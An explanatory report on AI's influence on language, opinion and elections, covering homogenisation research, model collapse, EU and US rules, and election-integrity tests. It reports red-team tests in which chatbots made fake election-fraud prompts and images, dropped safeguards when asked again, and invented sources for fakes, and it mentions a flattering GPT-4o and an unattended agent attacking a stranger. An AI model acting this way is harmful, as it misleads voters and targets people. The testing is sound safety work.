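Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time and collected 750 answers. The river appeared in 80.5% of them and the weaver in only 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket. Many rarer comparisons also appeared. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. The models do repeat themselves, but around one dominant metaphor, and users can get alternatives by asking for variety.

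They also questioned how the original researchers measured similarity. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the lists on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. The original study treated a score of 0.8 as a sign of convergence. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8, simply because they answered the same question. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. Neither team collected answers from people, who might also give similar ones.

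As its title indicates, *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) raises the further problem that the same measure responds to text length. If AI makes people's writing more uniform in length, the writing may look more uniform in content too. Doshi and Hauser's stories were all eight sentences long, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it.

One study, *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026), has tried to measure homogenisation across the web. It found that as AI text spread, newly published sites became more alike in meaning and more positive in tone, with no significant loss of factual accuracy or variety of style. According to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, the study tested six common fears on 33 monthly samples and found evidence only for the changes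 in meaning and tone. Anything else that changed steadily over those months could have produced the same association. The title of another 2026 paper, by Burtch, places the change in syntax and "not (necessarily)" in meaning, which is almost the reverse of what Dolezal, Alam and colleagues found.

### When training on AI output narrows a model

Developers train new models partly on text from the web, which now contains the output of earlier models. Each generation may therefore produce a narrower range of text than the last, a problem known as model collapse.

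The simplest cause is chance. Suppose 1% of human metaphors compare time to a tailor, and each new model learns from only 100 texts, all written by the model before it. The chance that none of the 100 mentions a tailor is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Once the tailor is missing, no later model can learn it. If diversity means the chance that two random texts use different metaphors, its expected value after *g* generations is:

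*diversity = starting diversity × (1 − 1 ÷ n)ᵍ*

Here *n* is the number of training texts. With 100 texts, about 13% of the original diversity remains after 200 generations. But if each training text has a 10% chance of being fresh text written by a human, lost metaphors can return, and diversity settles at about 95% of its original level.

Experiments on real models are consistent with this. In a 2024 Nature paper on model collapse, Shumailov and colleagues retrained a language model repeatedly on its own output and found that it lost rare material first. The damage was much milder when they kept a tenth of the original human text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that errors kept growing when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed within a limit when the output was added to the earlier data. Adding data is closer to what developers do, since they can keep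 their old archives.

Fresh text helps less if models exaggerate what is already common. If half of human writers choose the river and a model chooses it 80% of the time, a new model trained on text from both will overuse it from the start, however large its training set. Yakura and colleagues add that human language may not remain an independent source, because people are picking up the models' habits.

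The time metaphors show no sign of collapse so far. The river metaphor appeared in 90.2% of answers from the older models that Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined and in 80.5% of answers from the newer ones. But the older models were all open and answered a slightly different prompt, so the drop isn't evidence that models are becoming more varied.

### Who chose the drift?

People choose to publish most machine-made content. A fraudster who uploads 1,000 songs wants royalties, and a small newspaper that automates its weather report wants to save money. Neither is trying to change what the public thinks or likes, so their decisions to publish don't count as human direction here.

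People may well have prompted the religion on Moltbook, but it is unlikely that anyone planned the fashion for "delve". *Technohybridism* draws on Keller's older account of language change as the unintended result of many intentional acts. People who ask a chatbot to polish an email are trying to improve the email, not to make "meticulous" more common. Languages have always changed like this, but a single source has rarely talked to hundreds of millions of people separately.

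The drift doesn't depend on credulity either. A person who starts to say "mug" instead of "cup" after talking to an AI hasn't accepted a claim, so she had nothing to evaluate. She needn't admire AI or mistake it for a person. She could be called suggestible, but only in the sense that anyone who picks up a friend's expressions could.

This makes spoken vocabulary one of the better counterexamples even to the weaker claim that AI influence needs either direction or credulity. Both kinds of evidence have limits, though, because researchers chose the words in the experiment and nobody assigned the podcast speakers to use ChatGPT. The effect is also small, covering a few dozen words, mostly among people who talk about science and technology in public. The most famous of those words is now less common than it would have been without ChatGPT.

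That reversal may have been partly deliberate. Yakura and colleagues report that OpenAI reacted to the attention, and that its later models use "delve" less than people do when they edit text. OpenAI could decide whether to keep the habit even though it had not chosen it originally.

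## Who oversees AI influence, and what escapes them?

OpenAI could train its models to use "delve" less often, but no law required it to. Most rules on political influence apply to people who set out to mislead voters. The European Union's ban on manipulative AI also covers unintended influence, but only if it is likely to cause significant harm, which would be hard to show for a shift of a few points in opinion. Small side effects and anonymous agents therefore mostly escape these rules, and companies largely decide how hard to look for them.

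| Degree of direction | Rules most likely to apply | Do they depend on intent? |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen message | US state laws on AI in political adverts | Some do, while others require only a disclaimer |
| Chosen goal | AI companies' limits on campaign use; EU duties for systems meant to influence votes, from December 2027 | Largely, but the instruction is good evidence of intent |
| Own initiative | EU ban on manipulative techniques | No, but significant harm must be likely |
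| Side effect | The same ban, unless the manipulation is incidental; EU risk assessments for the largest platforms | No |

### Rules for deliberate campaigns

More than two dozen US states have laws on AI-made or deceptive media in election messages. Texas made it a crime in 2019 to create and publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. Michigan requires a disclaimer on political adverts made wholly or largely with AI, whatever the sponsor intended. The difference matters less for adverts, because a campaign that pays to attack its opponent wants to influence the result. Having to prove intent is a real obstacle only when the persuasion came from an AI agent or an accidental slant.

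These laws are also vulnerable in court. In 2025 a federal judge struck down two 2024 California laws. One banned deceptive election content, and the judge found that it violated freedom of speech. The other required large platforms to remove or label such content, which conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts.

There is little federal law on AI influence. Campaigns & Elections' *Campaigns Need AI Guardrails Before the 2026 Midterms* reports that the Federal Election Commission declined in 2024 to write new rules for AI adverts, though its existing rules on fraudulent misrepresentation can cover deliberate deception. MeriTalk's *Illumio CTO* reports that a bill to set technical standards for labelling AI content has passed a House committee but not the full House. These measures would do little against operators in Russia who hide their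 identities.

The EU classifies AI systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk. This classification brings duties such as risk management and human oversight, but the EU has postponed them until December 2027. The classification depends on the provider's intended use, so it wouldn't cover a general chatbot with an accidental slant.

AI companies can act faster than courts because they can read the prompts. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) bars campaigns from using its tools for messaging at scale but allows "human-directed" campaign work. So the company treats human direction as a safeguard, presumably because someone is then responsible for each message. But a company's ban covers only its own models. ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, and the campaign went ahead anyway.

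### An EU ban that does not require intent

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans a practice if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or the effect of appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made.
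4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that lawmakers added "effect" to the original proposal so that the ban would cover unintended changes in behaviour. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain that no human purpose is necessary, even though the word "purposefully" in the second condition seems to require one. A system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or because people rate them highly. The flattering version of GPT-4o emerged in much the same way.

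Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so high, the European Commission wants the ban read narrowly. It excludes lawful persuasion and, if the provider has taken suitable precautions, manipulation that is "merely incidental". "Significant harm" includes physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, according to the law firm Freshfields.

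Suppose the library agent invents five neighbours who all praise the tax. This is deceptive, and may change how some residents vote. But the tax costs a household $40 a year, and a changed vote is not obviously a harm of any of those four kinds. A chatbot that openly gives true arguments for the tax probably doesn't use a manipulative technique, even if it leaves out the arguments against. So although the ban doesn't require intent, it would rarely apply to the effects researchers have measured.

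Feeds come under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce foreseeable harm to public debate and elections, whether or not they intended it. The European Union's Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 law that amended the AI Act, gave the Commission power to enforce the AI Act against AI systems embedded in those platforms, presumably including Grok on X. Oversight starts with the platform's own risk assessment, so the company being examined is the first to judge its influence.

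### What the EU requires companies to disclose

The AI Act's disclosure duties don't depend on intent or harm. As *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains, most of them began to apply on 2 August 2026:

| Duty | Who has it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Let people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Disclose deepfakes, and AI-written text on matters of public interest | Those who use the system | 2 August 2026 |
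| Mark AI output so that software can recognise it | Providers of new systems | 2 August 2026 |
| The same marking | Providers of systems already on the market | 2 December 2026 |

The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the delay applies only to marking. There is also a large exception for text. An AI-written article needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

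These disclosure duties are meant to stop people from mistaking who wrote a message, but in the experiments on labels, people who knew that an AI had written a message were still persuaded by it. Disclosure can help people decide whom to trust, and it makes covert campaigns easier to punish. It does not address slant in a chatbot's answers when users already know they are talking to an AI.

### How the companies police themselves

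OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for before releasing a model. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list, saying it did not fit the revised framework's focus on severe harm, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company said it would instead handle the risk through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

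Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. The two companies disagreed about whether manipulation could cause a catastrophe, but neither designed its framework for a model that shifts the opinions of millions of people by a point or two.

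OpenAI and Anthropic both set up teams to watch for misuse for the US midterms. *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation* (Myers, 2026) describes OpenAI's team as more than a dozen people working around the clock in San Francisco, with a second centre in Washington. They read prompts that software has flagged and warn social media platforms about incoming campaigns. OpenAI opened the centre on 29 October, five days before the vote, although its investigators had been exposing influence operations for much longer. Anthropic had teams in San Francisco, New York and Washington.

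These teams look for people who misuse a chatbot. They would not find a slant in its ordinary answers, because no prompt would look suspicious.

### The Brennan Center's tests

Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested how AI tools handled election falsehoods. Its researchers wrote to six chatbots as election deniers would, using real people's profiles and posts as models. They asked about rigged voting machines, mass fraud and voting by noncitizens, and kept pressing when a chatbot disagreed.

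All six chatbots disputed every conspiracy theory. Lawrence Norden, who helped write the study, had expected them to give in to a persistent user. He told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that the chatbots often praised users' patriotism while giving them facts that contradicted their claims. Correcting users in this way is also influence, and the conspiracy experiments suggest that it changes some people's minds.

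The details were less reliable. Half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and one in three had a factual error. Claude, for instance, correctly explained why bribing one election worker could not rig an election, but wrongly claimed that officials count ballots only when party observers are present. Some citations had broken links, many of them to government pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

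The researchers then asked chatbots for 100 prompts that anyone could paste into an image generator to produce false evidence of fraud. Most refused, but Grok supplied them, with a note that its list of disallowed activities did not include election disinformation. Every tool they tested then produced convincing false content, including a person stuffing ballots into a drop box and a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters.

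Some refusals were easy to get around. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how the video and image tool Runway drew someone tampering with mail but left out the ballots. Gemini added them when the researchers asked. A slower version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a mark showing it was fictional, but a faster version removed the mark.

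Finally, the researchers showed the fake images to chatbots and asked whether the images were real. Most chatbots answered incorrectly, even about images they had made, and some invented a photographer or a news event to match. California has required AI companies to put hidden labels in generated images since August, but Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, found that most chatbots don't look for them. Norden named Gemini as the exception. One company's tool may not be able to read another's label.

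In October the center repeated the image tests on six generators. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports real safety improvements at only one company. ChatGPT responded to requests for scenes of election fraud with cartoons. A reporter who asked it for a realistic picture of ballot stuffing also got a cartoon (Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT has a clever new way to fight back against election deepfakes* (2026)). Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI, which had refused to make a fake executive order in April, produced one with some garbled text.

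The tests measured what the tools would make, not whether voters would see or believe it. Influence operations find it harder to reach an audience than to make pictures, so a better image filter might not hinder them much. The failure to recognise fakes may matter more, because even a careful person who doubts a picture and asks a chatbot about it could come away more certain that it is real.

### Wrong answers that nobody ordered

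Other tests also found that chatbots resist false claims. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that none of six models affirmed misleading election claims in English more than 4% of the time, but four of the six gave inaccurate or incomplete answers to more than 40% of prompts in Spanish.

AI tools also gave wrong answers to practical questions in English. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes tests of seven AI tools in October, in which 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate and 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter. Asked how to vote in a Michigan congressional district, for example, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers had partly used an automated connection.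 The researchers said they had compared this with the ordinary website and got similar results.

If each of the 8% of American adults who reported using a chatbot for election information had asked one question about how to vote, just under 0.5% of adults (0.08 × 0.059) would have received a potentially misleading answer. Far fewer would have lost their vote, since most would already have registered or checked elsewhere. Still, such an error can cause someone to lose their vote without changing anyone's opinion, even if no one intends it.

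It is also hard to hold anyone responsible. Laws on political adverts don't apply, because there is no advert. The European Commission says the EU's ban on deception may not cover false statements a chatbot makes by accident if the provider has warned users and added safeguards. It makes an exception for systems intended for or used in sensitive settings, including elections. It is unclear whether a general chatbot that answers a question about voting counts as such a system.

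### Looking for accounts that act together

Platforms can look for false or forbidden content, or for accounts that behave as a group. Checking content is a weak way to detect AI campaigns. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data engineer, told The Standard that people can keep altering a post until some version gets past the moderators. If a filter stops 95% of versions, the chance that at least one of 50 gets through is about 92%, assuming the filter judges each version independently. Knowing that AI wrote a post doesn't help much either, because so many ordinary people use AI to write.

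Behaviour is harder to disguise. If two accounts each shared 20 articles chosen at random from 10,000 recent ones, they would have 0.04 articles in common on average (20 × 20 ÷ 10,000). Two accounts with ten in common would stand out, whatever the articles were about. Real users don't choose at random, so investigators have to compare the accounts with people who have similar interests and look at other signs, such as when the accounts were created and when they post.

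This method works on swarms that boost one another, as the simulated agents did. It can't find an agent that acts alone, as MJ Rathbun did, and it doesn't apply to a ranking rule that shifts opinion while optimizing for engagement.

Fewer people are also looking for influence campaigns. Myers reports that Meta and other platforms have cut the teams that handled election disinformation, under pressure from Republicans who accused them of censorship. The Trump administration has dismantled federal teams that worked on foreign influence. Norden told Hendrix that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency no longer gives election officials the training and free services it used to. He said many officials would refuse the help if it came back because they no longer trust the federal government. States have replaced some of this help.

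Outside researchers could make up for part of the loss, but they can see less than before. X began charging for bulk access to posts in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers used to track what spread on its platforms. EU law gives approved researchers a right to data from the largest platforms. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for hindering researchers' access to public posts. Chatbot conversations are private, so outsiders can't track a slant spreading through them the way they can track a hashtag.

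### Who answers for an unattended agent?

To trace an agent, an investigator needs records from several sources. The platform has records of what the account posted and where it logged in from. The model's developer has the prompts, and the operator's computer may hold the agent's full log and personality file. MJ Rathbun's operator claimed to have switched between models from several companies, so none of them could have seen everything the agent was doing. With an open model, no developer has any prompts. The agent's target starts with only a username, and a court can't order a company to hand over records until someone identifies the company.

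Finding the operator might not settle who is responsible. An operator who only told an agent to fix bugs had no intention of influencing anyone, so a law that requires intent would not apply. The EU's ban doesn't require intent, but the AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties of those who deploy it. The exemption doesn't cover criminal activity or the company that supplied the system. A hobbyist whose agent publishes a misleading but legal attack might have no duty under the Act. Defamation law could apply if the attack contained damaging falsehoods, but the victim would first have to find the hobbyist.

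Campaigns & Elections proposes a simpler standard for political campaigns, under which they would take responsibility for every message their AI sends, keep records of the messages, and correct mistakes. If this standard applied to all agents, operators would be answerable for what they failed to supervise. An operator who replies "you respond, dont ask me" could no longer offer the defence that they never gave an order. But such a rule works only if someone can identify the operator.

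### What stronger duties would cost

Requiring everyone who runs an account to prove who they are is a problem for dissidents, whistleblowers and people with violent ex-partners, who have good reasons not to. Automatic detection also flags people by mistake. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's million accounts are covert agents, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It will flag 900 agents and 9,990 people, so only about one flagged account in 12 is an agent. Some of those people will be union members or churchgoers who agreed to post the same message, which is ordinary advocacy. A ban on unattended posting would also stop a volunteer's program that warns a town about floods.

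Restrictions on content have fared worse, at least in American courts. MS NOW's *California’s solution to fight AI disinformation is worse than the problem* (2024) argued that California's laws would ban parody and that fears of deepfakes had proved exaggerated in that year's elections. The measured effects of political AI have been small since then, which supports the second point and makes limits on speech harder to justify.

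Duties to keep records seem easier to defend. A rule could require companies that host agents to know who their customers are but disclose this only under a court order, so operators would stay anonymous to the public. The rule would miss people who run agents on their own computers, but it would help in cases like an agent's attack on a stranger, where the harm is clear but it's hard to tell who is responsible.

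Side effects need measurement more than investigation. Detecting a one-point shift in opinion takes about 28,800 people split into two groups. A study that size is expensive for a university, but it would need only 0.003% of ChatGPT's billion users. Large developers could randomly assign consenting users to different versions of a chatbot, survey them some weeks later, and publish the difference. This would not restrict anyone's speech, and it could detect an effect that wouldn't show up in prompts or logs.

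The danger is that a government might misuse the results. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed treating chatbots that companies steer towards "undisclosed ideological objectives" as possible consumer fraud. The Present Age's *Trusting Chatbots with Our Ballots (At the Worst Possible Moment)* (2026) objects that the Trump administration would decide what counts as ideological. A president who dislikes accurate answers about election fraud could call them a slant and press companies to change them. That would replace a side effect, or a correct answer, with a message chosen by the state. Someone independent of the government and the developers would have to write the survey questions.
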